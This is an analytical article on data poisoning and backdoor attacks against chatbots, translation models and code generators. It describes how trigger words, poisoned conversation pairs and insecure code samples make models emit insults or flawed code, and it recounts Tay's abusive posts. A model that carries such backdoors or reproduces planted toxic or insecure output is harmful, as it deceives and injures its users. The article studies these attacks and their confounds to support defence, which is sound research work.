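# How architecture and fine-tuning affect the vulnerability of dialogue systems to data poisoning

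## Dialogue models, their training stages and data poisoning

A dialogue system, or chatbot, is a program that converses with people in ordinary language. Developers once wrote rules by hand to produce its replies. Nearly all current systems instead use a language model, a neural network that learns from example text which words tend to follow which. In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters training examples so that the finished model behaves as the attacker wants. The model may insult its users, or it may behave normally until a chosen phrase comes up.

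The same amount of poisoned data harms some models more than others. The difference could come from the model's architecture, its training, or both, and these causes are hard to tell apart.

### From a conversation to training examples

A chatbot trains on pairs. One half of a pair is the context, meaning the last few turns of a conversation; the other half is the response, meaning the turn that came next. Suppose Ana writes "My bike has a flat tyre", Ben asks "Do you have a repair kit?", Ana says "Yes, but the glue is dry", Ben suggests "Try the shop on Mill Road", and Ana ends with "Good idea". If the context may hold up to three turns, this exchange gives four pairs:

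| Context | Response |
|---|---|
| turn 1 | turn 2 |
| turns 1–2 | turn 3 |
| turns 1–3 | turn 4 |
| turns 2–4 | turn 5 |

When one of the speakers is the chatbot, the developer will usually keep only the context-response pairs in which the other speaker gives the response, since a model that trains on its own replies reinforces its own mistakes. Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023) followed this rule in *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*. Using a three-turn context, they took five pairs from each of 24,000 ten-turn conversations, for a total of 120,000.

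Training then adjusts the network's weights, written θ, to make the recorded responses more probable. For a context *c* and a response *r* made of tokens (words or pieces of words) the loss is

$$\ell(\theta; c, r) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|r|} \log p_\theta(r_t \mid c, r_{<t})$$

Each term is the log-probability of one token given the context and the earlier response tokens. If the model gives "Good" a probability of 0.2 after Ben's suggestion, and then gives "idea" 0.5, the whole response has probability 0.1 and the loss is −ln 0.1, about 2.3. The loss gets closer to zero as the model gives the response a higher probability.

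This formula applies equally to kind and cruel replies. If Ana's last turn had been an insult, training would have made insults more probable after helpful suggestions.

### Recurrent, convolutional and transformer networks

Several kinds of network can compute the probability in the loss. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and uses each one to update its hidden state, a fixed-size list of numbers that is all it carries forward. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a recurrent network with gates that control what the state keeps. A convolutional network applies small filters across the text, each covering a few neighbouring tokens. Stacking layers widens the span, so distant words affect one another only in the upper layers. A transformer uses attention, in which each token draws directly on every other token it has access to, with weights that the network computes for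 each input. This lets a word from three turns back affect the next word without its information passing through the tokens in between.

Recurrent, convolutional and transformer networks can all carry a backdoor. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* that the risk began with recurrent and convolutional networks, because older statistical language models had too few parameters to hold a backdoor. It is reasonable to guess from their design that transformers learn to link an early phrase to a late reply more easily than recurrent networks do, but this needs to be tested by experiment.

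Dialogue models also differ in architecture, independently of the first distinction. An encoder-decoder model, such as BART, T5 or BlenderBot, encodes the whole context with one network and generates the response with another. A decoder-only model, such as DialoGPT, Llama or the GPT models, uses a single network that processes context and response as one sequence and continues it token by token. The loss above applies to both architectures.

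### Who can reach the data at each stage

Modern chatbots pass through several rounds of training, and a different set of people can reach the data in each.

In pretraining, the first stage, the network learns to predict the next token, or to restore missing ones, in a very large body of text, most of it from the web. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards institute NIST, cites an estimate of 11 trillion tokens for a model of 520 billion parameters. No one reads that much text before training on it. Anyone can contribute text by publishing pages that a crawler collects, or by taking over a web address after it appears on a published list of training sources.

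Fine-tuning comes next and uses far less data, of better quality. Instruction tuning uses pairs of requests and good answers, while dialogue fine-tuning uses conversations like those the chatbot is meant to have. *Optimus* (Cheruvu, Kanchi et al., 2025) describes how this data becomes contaminated. An attacker can upload a poisoned conversation dataset to a public repository or post toxic exchanges on a forum that developers scrape, and a third-party supplier can poison the data it sells. Contamination also happens without an attacker, because forums already contain plenty of abuse.

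In preference training, people pick the better of two responses. The developer either fits a separate reward model to these judgements and trains the chatbot to score well on it, or trains the chatbot directly on the judgements. The annotators are the people with access to the data at this stage, and developers often recruit many of them.

The last training stage comes after release. In dialogue-based learning, the developer periodically retrains the chatbot on its recent conversations, so every user supplies training data. A well-known case is Microsoft's Tay, which the company withdrew from Twitter soon after users taught it to post abusive messages. Attackers have the easiest access at this stage, but they have limited control over the training data because, as Weeks and colleagues point out, they write only one side of the conversation and other users are talking to the bot too.

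A thousand poisoned examples make up a tenth of a fine-tuning set of ten thousand, but only a tiny share of a pretraining corpus. The later training stages therefore seem more vulnerable, although some experiments have found that the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share.

All of these attackers tamper with data and leave the training itself to the victim. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the training procedure and hands over a finished model. A model poisoner has far more control, for instance over the loss function, so a success rate from that setting is weak evidence of what someone who can only plant a few forum posts could achieve.

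### Indiscriminate poisoning, backdoors and adversarial prompts

An indiscriminate attack worsens a model's responses to inputs in general. Such an attack on a classifier usually aims to lower its accuracy. Weeks and colleagues define an indiscriminate attack on a chatbot as one that raises the share of arbitrary inputs, toxic or harmless, that draw a toxic reply. The attacker cannot choose which users receive those replies.

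A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input. The trigger may be a word or phrase, but Fendley and colleagues also record triggers that consist of a topic, a writing style or a sentence structure. Without the trigger the model should behave like a clean one, which is why ordinary testing tends to miss it. The person who sets it off need not be the attacker. If the trigger is a common expression of some political view, the users who hold that view will activate it themselves. (Security taxonomies also list targeted poisoning, which changes the output on a few inputs fixed in advance and needs no trigger.)

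Both differ from adversarial prompts, which act on a finished model through its input and leave its weights unchanged. Chatbots that nobody has deliberately poisoned can still give toxic replies. *Why So Toxic?* (2022) reports that two public chatbots gave toxic responses to about 8% of queries taken from the forum 4chan. Harmless queries preceded 5.21% of the toxic responses from a small BlenderBot and 2.68% of those from a second bot. A prompt of this kind affects the conversation in which someone types it, whereas poisoning changes the weights of the model that every later user talks to.

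### Why a rare trigger costs so little

Let a training set contain a fraction ρ of poisoned examples, the poisoning rate. Cheng and colleagues write the training objective as a sum over clean examples plus a sum over poisoned ones. Dividing by the total number of examples turns it into a weighted mix of two averages:

$$L(\theta) = (1-\rho)\,L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) + \rho\,L_{\text{poison}}(\theta)$$

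At a poisoning rate of 1%, the clean term has 99 times the weight of the poisoned term. A backdoor still works because the two terms mostly apply to different inputs. If they applied to the same inputs, the clean term would dominate.

Take a group of contexts *x*, for instance all those that contain a certain word. Write p_clean(x) for the share of clean examples that fall in the group and p_poison(x) for the share of poisoned ones. The fraction of training examples in the group that come from the attacker is

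$$w(x) = \frac{\rho\,p_{\text{poison}}(x)}{(1-\rho)\,p_{\text{clean}}(x) + \rho\,p_{\text{poison}}(x)}$$

If a model fits its data perfectly and distinguishes contexts only by whether they belong to the group, it will give the attacker's response to contexts in the group with probability w(x). *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) starts from the same mixture in its analysis of classifiers.

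Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 training pairs are poisoned, and each poisoned pair has the trigger in its context. If the trigger is a word that occurs in one clean context in 10,000, about 10 clean pairs contain it. Then 1,000 of the 1,010 examples with that word carry the attacker's response, so w is about 99%, and the attack affects only about 10 of the 99,000 clean contexts. If the word instead occurs in a tenth of clean contexts, 9,900 clean pairs outnumber the 1,000 poisoned ones, w falls to about 9%, and the wrong replies are spread across the tenth of ordinary contexts that contain the word. An indiscriminate attacker's poisoned contexts look like clean ones, so w is about 1% everywhere, and the attacker can raise it only by supplying more poison.

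Formal work on classifiers is consistent with this. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) derives finite-sample error bounds in which raising the poisoning rate strengthens the backdoor but damages clean performance. Triggered inputs interfere less when they lie far from the clean data. In *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, one backdoored model classified 99% of a clean sample correctly at a poisoning rate of 5% but 92% at 10%, so the loss of clean accuracy stays small only up to a certain poisoning rate.

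Real networks fall short of the perfect fit for two reasons. Training stops after a limited number of updates, so the model may never fully learn the poisoned pattern. The same weights also serve all inputs, so what the model learns about triggered contexts can affect its behaviour in others. Greater capacity presumably reduces both problems. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* that deep networks can memorise poisoned samples without much loss on benign ones because they have so many parameters. If architecture and fine-tuning method affect vulnerability, they do so largely through these two problems.

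### Measures, and what to compare them with

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that produce the attacker's target behaviour. Fendley and colleagues define it through a success function F that scores each output between 0 and 1:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F(y_i, M(x_i))$$

Here *M* is the poisoned model, the *x*ᵢ are *n* triggered inputs and the *y*ᵢ are their reference outputs. When the target is a fixed sentence, F checks whether the output matches or contains it. When the target is "something toxic", F has to be a classifier, and its errors affect the ASR. Fendley and colleagues measure persistence by fine-tuning the poisoned model further, or applying a defence, and then computing the ASR again.

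The response toxicity rate (RTR) is the share of test inputs that receive a response classified as toxic. Weeks and colleagues tuned their classifier to avoid false alarms. It had a precision of 95.8% and a recall of 65.9%, so it missed about a third of toxic text. The RTRs they report are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

False activation occurs when a model shows the target behaviour on inputs without the trigger. For a toxic backdoor, its rate is the RTR on clean inputs. When a trigger has several parts, testers also need to check inputs that contain only some of them.

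Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, measures how well a model predicts held-out responses. In the example above, a total loss of 2.3 over two tokens gives e^1.15, or about 3.2, as if the model were choosing among roughly three equally likely tokens at each step. Other automatic scores rate the model's own replies. Weeks and colleagues used GRADE, which scores how well a reply fits its context, and GRUEN, which scores grammar and fluency regardless of context. A fluent insult can score well on GRUEN, so a good score for quality is not evidence that a model is free of poisoning.

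Each of these numbers means little without the same number from an unpoisoned model trained in the same way on the same clean data. When Weeks and colleagues retrained their BART chatbot on unpoisoned conversations, its RTR on toxic inputs was 0.64%. Cheruvu and colleagues fine-tuned a BART of the same size on harmless data and measured 2.5% for offensive language, and 10% for a group of subtler faults such as agreeing with a toxic statement or ignoring signs of distress. None of these models was poisoned, but the prompts, fine-tuning data and classifiers differed. An RTR of 10% would therefore indicate a serious attack in the first experiment, but in the last it is the rate for an unpoisoned model.

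The ASR needs the same check, since a clean model may also give hostile replies to a trigger that names a heated topic. The quality scores need it too, because clean retraining can change them. One round of it lowered BlenderBot's GRADE score from 0.84 to 0.79, and anyone who compared a poisoned BlenderBot with the original release would have blamed that drop on the poison. Perplexity fell from 38.65 to 1.79 in the same round, but Weeks and colleagues measured the two values on different test sets, which may explain most of the fall.

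Two studies use "injection rate" to mean different things, so comparing their doses requires care. Weeks and colleagues use it for the share of conversations with at least one toxic utterance, while Cheruvu and colleagues use it for the share of context-response pairs that are poisoned, which is the poisoning rate. If one reply in five is toxic in each affected conversation, an injection rate of 10% in the first sense is a poisoning rate of 2%.

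### Why two chatbots are rarely a fair comparison

Suppose one chatbot turns toxic under attack and another barely changes. This shows that the second has the safer architecture only if the two are alike in every other way, and they almost never are. A comparison is confounded when a difference other than the one under study could also explain the result.

Cheruvu and colleagues attacked three chatbots. This is how they stood before any poison, with the RTR measured on toxic contexts in the offensive-language experiments:

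| | BART | BlenderBot | LLaMA-2-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | encoder-decoder | encoder-decoder | decoder-only |
| Parameters | 140 million | 400 million | 7 billion |
| Earlier training | general text | dialogue chosen for empathy and other traits | instructions, then preference training for safety |
| Fine-tuning | all weights | all weights | small added matrices (QLoRA) |
| Unpoisoned RTR | 2.5% | 4.6% | 8.8% |
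| Unpoisoned perplexity | 17.42 | 9.24 | 4.27 |

Among these models, only LLaMA-2-Chat is decoder-only, had safety training, and kept its original weights frozen during fine-tuning. It is also more than 17 times as large as the next largest. Any of these four differences could explain a gap between its results under attack and those of the other models. The perplexities are also not strictly comparable, because the models split text into tokens differently.

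The two chatbots of Weeks and colleagues look better matched. Both are encoder-decoder transformers, so network family cannot explain any gap between them. But they differ in size, earlier training data and the schedule of the attacked training round. Both made six passes over 60,000 pairs, but the BART chatbot took 8 pairs per update and BlenderBot took 128, so the BART chatbot made about 45,000 updates and BlenderBot about 2,800. BlenderBot's learning rate was seven times higher. Different models also simulated the users who talked to each chatbot.

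Better experiments change one factor at a time. They compare several sizes from a single model family, one model under several fine-tuning methods, or several architectures trained from scratch on identical data. Even then, using the same training schedule throughout can make the comparison unfair, because a learning rate that suits one network can leave another undertrained. An undertrained model may resist the poison only because it has learned little overall.

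## Transformers, convolutional networks and pretrained models compared on translation

Fairer comparisons exist for machine translation, where models are small enough for researchers to train several architectures from scratch on identical data. A translation model is a sequence-to-sequence model, which takes one text as input and produces another. It is trained with the same loss as a chatbot, with the source sentence as the context and the translation as the response.

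In an early study of a single architecture, *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) trained a German-English transformer on 160,239 sentence pairs, a few of which translated one drink as another. Once more than 30 poisoned pairs named the drink, the model made the mistake in all 36 test sentences. They also used gradients to find other words with a similar effect on training, which let them build concealed examples that never contain the full trigger phrase. They needed up to 150 of these to push the attack success rate above 40%.

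### One keyword in three models

Chen, Cheng and Huang (2023), in *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models*, poisoned different models in the same way. Their keyword attack trains a model to output one chosen word when a name appears in the source sentence. In a small share of the training pairs, they replaced a pronoun in the English sentence with a surname and the matching word in the translation with an insult. A model with this backdoor puts the insult where the name belongs and translates the rest of the sentence normally. The poisoned sentences read so naturally that ONION, which detects words that make a sentence less fluent, caught almost none of them.

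They attacked a transformer and a convolutional network, both trained from scratch on the poisoned data, and a second transformer pretrained on clean data. The English-German training set had 4.5 million pairs and the English-Czech set 1 million. One test set had 91 news sentences in which the name replaced a pronoun, as in training. The other had 1,000 real tweets that already contained the name, in any position. Each cell below gives the ASR in per cent on news sentences, then on tweets.

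| Language and rate | Poisoned pairs | Transformer | Convolutional | Pretrained transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, 0.02% | 900 | 90.3 / 88.3 | 82.6 / 54.7 | 31.3 / 17.3 |
| German, 0.1% | 4,500 | 92.5 / 93.5 | 86.9 / 68.9 | 68.3 / 45.0 |
| German, 0.2% | 9,000 | 96.7 / 93.8 | 89.4 / 75.6 | 76.5 / 84.7 |
| Czech, 0.02% | 200 | 81.4 / 89.5 | 78.9 / 76.1 | 35.6 / 11.3 |
| Czech, 0.1% | 1,000 | 88.7 / 88.6 | 84.5 / 75.9 | 71.0 / 63.0 |
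| Czech, 0.2% | 2,000 | 93.6 / 90.6 | 89.7 / 77.5 | 78.8 / 88.2 |

Even a poisoning rate of 0.02% requires an attacker to plant 900 sentences in the German set. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) points out that earlier papers often report only the rate. The count can also mislead. On tweets, 200 poisoned pairs affected the Czech transformer as much as 900 affected the German one. The Czech model trained for 200,000 updates and the German model for 300,000, but on 4.5 times as much data. If the batches were the same size, the Czech model would have trained on each poisoned pair three times as often.

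### Why the convolutional network resisted more

The transformer had the higher ASR in all twelve comparisons with the convolutional network. On the news sentences the gaps are small. The difference between 90.3% and 82.6% is about seven sentences out of 91, which could be chance. On the tweets, the German gap at the same rate is 34 points over 1,000 texts, far too large to be sampling error. However, Chen and colleagues give only one figure per setting, so it is unclear how much the results vary between training runs.

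The position of the name in the two test sets may explain the wider gap. In the poisoned training pairs and the news sentences, the name always replaces "him" or "her". In the tweets, it may be the subject, the first word or part of a full name. The transformer evidently learned to respond to the name almost anywhere, while the convolutional network depended more on the surrounding words. This could be because the convolutional network builds its representations from small groups of neighbouring tokens, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

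The convolutional network was also a worse translator. On BLEU, which measures overlap with human reference translations, the unpoisoned transformer scored 28.01 for German and 23.34 for Czech, while the unpoisoned convolutional network scored 24.06 and 22.13. (An appendix table swaps the 23.34 and the 24.06.) The gap between the two models in ASR, like the gap in BLEU, is wider for German than for Czech at every poisoning rate on both test sets. The convolutional network may therefore have resisted the poison only because it had learned less overall.

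The training procedures also differed. The transformer used the Adam optimiser, and the convolutional network used Nesterov's method with a fixed learning rate. The appendix is inconsistent about the number of updates. It first gives 300,000 for German and 200,000 for Czech, then 300,000 for the transformer and 200,000 for the convolutional network. If the second version is right, the convolutional network was trained for a third fewer updates than the transformer.

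An independent experiment that also included a recurrent network produced the same ranking. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning*, trained three architectures from scratch on about 197,000 German-English pairs from recorded talks. Their poison made the models insert a hostile word before the translation of a chosen term. The three models ranked the same at every dose tested, from 2 to 8,192 poisoned pairs.

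| | Transformer | Convolutional | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by ASR | highest | middle | lowest |
| Mean BLEU | 29.6 | 26.9 | 25.2 |
| Parameters | 61 million | 187 million | 129 million |

Vulnerability rose with translation quality but not with parameter count, since the smallest model was the easiest to poison. Xu and colleagues suggest that a model that learns translations better also learns malicious ones better. Three models would fall into the same order on two measures by chance one time in six, so this table alone is weak evidence, but the results for German and Czech point the same way. A better test would stop training each network at the same BLEU score and then compare the ASRs, because any remaining gap could not come from translation quality.

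### Whether clean pretraining protects the model

At a poisoning rate of 0.02%, training first on clean German data cut the ASR on news sentences from 90.3% to 31.3%. Chen and colleagues say this is because the name and the insult never occurred in the clean data and the model had few updates in which to learn the new pair.

The second explanation holds up well against the training schedule. If an update covers *B* training pairs, the number of poisoned pairs that a model sees over *U* updates is roughly

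$$N_{\text{seen}} = \rho \, B \, U$$

where ρ is the poisoning rate and repeats count each time. The German transformer trained from scratch made 300,000 updates on poisoned data. The pretrained one made only 30,000. With 1,000 pairs per update, a rate of 0.02% gives 60,000 sightings for the first model and 6,000 for the second. The pretrained model reaches 60,000 only at a rate of 0.2%.

The more even comparison is therefore between poisoning rates of 0.02% from scratch and 0.2% after pretraining. For German, the ASRs at these rates are 90.3% from scratch and 76.5% after pretraining on news sentences, and 88.3% and 84.7% on tweets. For Czech, they are 81.4% and 78.8% on news sentences, and 89.5% and 88.2% on tweets. The gap on German tweets falls from 71 points to less than 4. The match is imperfect because the higher rate also supplies ten times as many different poisoned sentences, each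 seen a tenth as often, and variety may help a backdoor generalise. Still, most of the apparent protection probably came from the short schedule.

The explanation that the words were unseen is weaker, because the models trained from scratch also saw the name and the insult only in the poison, and they learned the link easily. Rarity usually helps the attacker. Xu and colleagues tried ten different words as the malicious insertion, and the rarer ones tended to give a higher ASR, with a correlation of −0.47 between frequency and success. Unseen words could still matter in a narrower way. Each clean update lowers the probability the model gives to words that do not occur, so a pretrained model may start with a lower probability for the insult than a random network does. Repeating the fine-tuning with familiar words would have tested this.

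An experiment on images also suggests that clean pretraining slows the learning of a backdoor. *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (2025) trained one image classifier from scratch and another from weights pretrained on clean images, both on the same data containing 100 poisoned images. The pretrained classifier was much less likely to learn the backdoor, most clearly in the first 100,000 iterations. The paper's explanation is that a spurious pattern is harder to learn once the network has learned the natural features.

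If poisoning takes time to work, stopping training early should help. When Wallace and colleagues poisoned a pretrained sentiment classifier, its accuracy on clean text rose quickly and levelled off while the attack success rate (ASR) was still climbing. Stopping sooner than usual gave moderate protection but somewhat reduced accuracy. However, a defender who does not know the trigger cannot measure the ASR, and so has no good way to choose when to stop.

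Xu and colleagues found that a translation model was more vulnerable after clean pretraining and poisoned fine-tuning than after training from scratch on the same poisoned data. This appears to contradict the findings above, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of pretraining. It was designed to test whether including correct translations of the target term in pretraining would protect a model. The model trained from scratch therefore had those translations mixed in with the poison, while the pretrained model had them only in the earlier stage, and fine-tuning largely erased their effect. Developers can still use the result to decide where to put clean counter-examples.

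Their test on a larger system shows that starting from a strong, clean model does not guarantee protection when the fine-tuning set is small. They fine-tuned the winning German-English system from the 2019 WMT translation contest on the recorded talks, and 32 poisoned pairs gave an ASR of nearly 80%. When they trained the same design from scratch on 29.6 million pairs, 2,048 poisoned pairs gave 53% and 4,096 gave 87%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining, because the larger training set also contained 6,356 competing correct translations of the term.

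Pretraining on general text offered no reliable protection either. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of BART to summarise 287,000 news articles. When 0.02% of the articles (about 57) were poisoned, the larger model had an ASR of 61.2% on news and the smaller one 60.5%. At 0.2%, the figures were 90.3% and 90.1%. They judged training BART from scratch too expensive, so there is no unpretrained version to compare these results with.

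### The opposite ranking among code generators

In *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators*, Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues (2024) found pretrained models easier to poison. The models they tested turn an English description into a few lines of Python. The attacker leaves the description unchanged and replaces the safe code with a working version that has a security flaw. The attacker inserts no trigger, so any request that resembles a poisoned description may lead the model to generate flawed code.

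The dataset contained 823 descriptions. Between 5 and 40 of the training examples (0.7% to 5.8%) were poisoned. Code quality in the table is a similarity score against a reference solution, measured before the attack.

| | CodeT5+ | CodeBERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained parts | encoder and decoder | encoder | none |
| Mean ASR | 37.4% | 24.2% | 9.9% |
| Code quality | 48.2% | 46.0% | 26.8% |

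The LSTM's low ASR is partly due to its poor code. An output counts as a success only if a human reviewer finds the right kind of security flaw in it, and a model that cannot write a working encryption call has trouble writing a weak one. Across all experiments, code quality and ASR had a correlation of about 0.44. The samples were also small. With 20 poisoned examples, the LSTM's ASRs of 6% to 9% correspond to two or three insecure outputs from 33 or 34 requests.

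CodeT5+ scored barely higher than CodeBERT, so quality does not obviously explain the gap between the two pretrained models. But the near tie may understate their difference in quality. A later study that fine-tuned both, *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025), found a substantial difference and noted that CodeBERT was designed mainly to represent code rather than write it. Cotroneo and colleagues attribute about 35% of the variation in ASR to the choice of model, which combines the effects of architecture, size and pretraining, and 37% to the poisoning rate.

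The two results can be reconciled by what each model gained from pretraining. A transformer can learn to translate from 4.5 million sentence pairs without pretraining. At the lowest poisoning rate, the German model trained from scratch scored 27.99 BLEU and the pretrained one 27.96. Pretraining had added no skill by then, and the poisoned round of training was short. But a network cannot learn Python from a few hundred code examples, so pretraining supplied nearly all the skill that CodeT5+ needed to reproduce the poison. CodeT5+ had probably already seen many of the insecure functions in public code, whereas the German insult was new to the translation model.

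On this account, a model learns the poisoned behavior when it is good enough at the task and trains on the poisoned examples often enough. Neither experiment proves this, because each changed two factors at once. Chen and colleagues changed both the starting weights and the number of poisoned updates, and did not test a pretrained model that makes the full 300,000 updates on poisoned data. Cotroneo and colleagues compared pretrained transformers with a recurrent network that had not been pretrained, and did not test a transformer with the design of CodeT5+ that starts from random weights.

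*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) complicates this account. It tested a backdoor meant to bypass safety training in GPT-2, TinyLlama, LLaMA-2 7B and Mistral 7B. GPT-2, the oldest, had the highest attack success rate (ASR). It also lost accuracy on clean inputs, while the Llama models kept more of theirs and had a slightly lower ASR. The paper attributes this to architecture, but all four models are decoder-only transformers, and they also differ in size and pretraining data. GPT-2's loss of accuracy suggests that it had trouble distinguishing triggered inputs from ordinary ones, as one would expect of a network with less capacity.

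### Whole sentences, and what changes in dialogue

The keyword attack suits translation because most source words have a counterpart in the output. It failed when Chen and colleagues never paired the name directly with the insult. They put the name into some English sentences without changing the German, and put the insult into other German sentences opposite an ordinary pronoun. The transformer learned to translate the name as "him" and "him" as the insult, but never connected the name with the insult.

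A chatbot's reply has no such word-by-word counterpart in the context, so the closer analogy is the sentence attack, in which the trigger forces a complete fixed sentence. This attack was weaker than the keyword attack. Putting the name into ordinary sentences hardly ever produced the full target, so the attackers also used very short inputs built around the name. At a rate of 0.2%, the best version of the sentence attack had an ASR of 53.3% on tweets, compared with 93.8% for the keyword attack on the same transformer.

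Its success also depended heavily on the name's position in the sentence. The ASR was 99.5% when the name came first, 88.5% when it came second and 28.5% when it came last. In a third attack, the target output was the marker that ends a translation. The model stopped exactly where the name had stood in 88.2% of tweets with the name in second place, 53.2% with it in fourth place and none with it in first place. Part of the decline from second to fourth place comes from the measure, which counts a stop as a failure if German word order has moved it by one word. The attack probably failed with the name in first place because a name that replaces "him" or "her" rarely opens a sentence, so the training data had few examples of an empty translation. Testing a chatbot with the trigger in only one position could therefore give a badly wrong estimate of the ASR in conversation, where the trigger may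 appear anywhere in several turns.

Dialogue also has more acceptable answers than translation. Suppose 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned examples contain the trigger. In translation, most of the clean examples use the same rendering, so the correct and malicious versions are about equally likely. In dialogue, the 1,000 clean contexts may have 1,000 different replies. A fixed malicious reply then has a probability of about one half, while no clean reply has a probability above one in 2,000. A chatbot that always gives its most probable reply would give the attacker's. This advantage shrinks if the attacker wants varied insults, because the poisoned examples are then spread over many replies too.

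The same variety makes detection harder, because an unusual reply may be valid. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Natural Language Generation* (2021) addresses this by estimating how probable the input is given the output, using a model trained on clean data to predict inputs from outputs.

Wallace and colleagues expected translation to be the hardest of their tasks to poison, because its inputs and outputs match almost one to one. Their results do not clearly support this. They fine-tuned a small pretrained language model on about 50,000 Reddit comments, and it took at least 50 poisoned examples naming a chosen product before the model began to write negative sentences about that product. The attack on the translation model reached 100% success with just over 30. However, the attack on the language model had a harder target, a general tone rather than a fixed phrase, and that model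 started from pretrained weights while the translation model started from random ones. The language model was prompted with only the product's name and no prior conversation.

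## Toxic users against two chatbots, a fine-tuned BART and BlenderBot

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft launched a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, with the persona of a good-natured young American woman. Within hours Tay was posting racist messages. Two days later Peter Lee, the company's head of research, wrote that Microsoft was "deeply sorry for the unintended offensive and hurtful tweets" (Vanian, *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, 2016).

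Lee blamed a "critical oversight". Microsoft had stress-tested Tay but had not prepared for users who coordinated to exploit a weakness. According to Engadget's *Microsoft shows what it learned from its Tay AI's racist tirade* (2016), the weakness made Tay repeat vile statements. If Tay only repeated what users fed it, they did not need to affect its training, and the incident was closer to an adversarial prompt than to data poisoning. But eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that Tay parroted users at first and later produced offensive remarks of its own, which looks more like learning.

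Weeks and colleagues treat Tay as a failure of dialogue-based learning, but note that little technical information about the incident is available. Their experiment measures how hostile users can affect a chatbot that retrains on its conversations, comparing two chatbots under the same attacks.

### A simulated public

Weeks and colleagues used other chatbots to play the users because of the cost and ethical concerns of recruiting people. For each victim chatbot, they generated the 24,000 ten-turn conversations described earlier, each starting from a line of PersonaChat, a collection of friendly small talk between crowd workers. Each training run used a random 60,000 of the resulting 120,000 context-response pairs, and the results are averages over five runs.

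The attacker is a program with one or more user accounts. It writes only the user's side of a conversation, and does so in a chosen share of conversations, called the injection rate. In the indiscriminate attack, every turn it writes is toxic. If it writes all five user turns in those conversations, an injection rate of 1% puts about 600 toxic replies among the 60,000 pairs, and a rate of 30% puts about 18,000. A 30% rate is very high for a popular chatbot, since the attacker would need to hold nearly a third of its conversations.

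The toxic text came from three sources:

- **Tweets.** The attacker picks at random from 1,351 abusive tweets and ignores the conversation.
- **A toxic chatbot.** Weeks and colleagues fine-tuned a BART on 249,000 toxic exchanges from Reddit, so that it insults people in a way that fits what they have just written.
- **A prompted model.** GPT-J, a general decoder-only model with 6 billion parameters, writes rude replies on instruction, with no extra training.

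The toxic chatbot was trained only on toxic replies, but it gave toxic answers to harmless messages just 40% of the time. So the attackers had to generate several candidate replies for each turn and keep the most toxic one.

The simulation does not model user accounts. A real developer could look for accounts that behave oddly, as the makers of BlenderBot 3 had already done with hostile users, and a real attacker could also tamper with users' ratings. Weeks and colleagues also did not discard poor replies before training, although earlier work on dialogue-based learning recommends it. Both choices probably make the attack look somewhat easier than it would be in practice.

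### The two victims

Weeks and colleagues built the first chatbot by fine-tuning BART-base, a model with 140 million parameters, on DailyDialog, a set of 13,118 conversations from websites for learners of English. They consider this chatbot typical of those that individuals build and share online.

The other chatbot is BlenderBot, from Facebook's AI laboratory. Roller, Dinan and colleagues (*Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, 2020) pretrained it on Reddit discussions and then fine-tuned it on conversations that show personality, knowledge and empathy. They report that this fine-tuning can also reduce the toxicity a model picks up from large collections of text. Their models had 90 million, 2.7 billion and 9.4 billion parameters. Weeks and colleagues attacked a 400-million-parameter distilled version, which is a smaller network trained to imitate a larger one.

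Both chatbots are small encoder-decoder transformers of an earlier generation. Weeks and colleagues also tried DialoGPT, a decoder-only chatbot, but its training did not converge and it produced nonsense. They could not fine-tune GPT-3 or ChatGPT because the weights were not public, and they could not afford to retrain the larger BlenderBots. The experiment therefore does not show how encoder-decoder and decoder-only chatbots differ.

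### Toxicity without a trigger

The table gives the response toxicity rate (RTR) in per cent at an injection rate of 30%. The clean inputs are from PersonaChat. The toxic inputs are Reddit comments that had received a toxic reply from a person, which is the most favourable condition for the attack.

| Source of the poison | BART, clean | BlenderBot, clean | BART, toxic | BlenderBot, toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
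| Tweets | 1.52 | 0.56 | 38.16 | 36.94 |
| Toxic chatbot | 21.98 | 7.60 | 60.52 | 40.06 |
| Prompted model | 1.96 | 1.92 | 31.34 | 43.22 |

Weeks and colleagues conclude that BlenderBot is more resilient than BART, mainly because its RTR on clean inputs under the strongest poison was lower (7.60%, compared with 21.98% for BART). This gap is far larger than the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of about 1 point for each chatbot.

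On toxic inputs, however, the ranking depends on the source of the poison. BlenderBot did much better than BART against poison from the toxic chatbot, about the same against the tweets, and clearly worse against poison from the prompted model. With the prompted model's poison, BlenderBot had the higher RTR on toxic inputs at every injection rate from 5% to 40%, and BART did worse only at 1%.

This poison may be strong because the toxic chatbot is also a BART. Text that one BART generates is presumably easy for another to learn, because the two share an architecture and pretraining. Weeks and colleagues offer a different explanation, that replies that fit the conversation are easier to learn than random tweets. That may be right, but the prompted model's replies also fit the conversation, and against BART they were less effective on toxic inputs than the tweets were.

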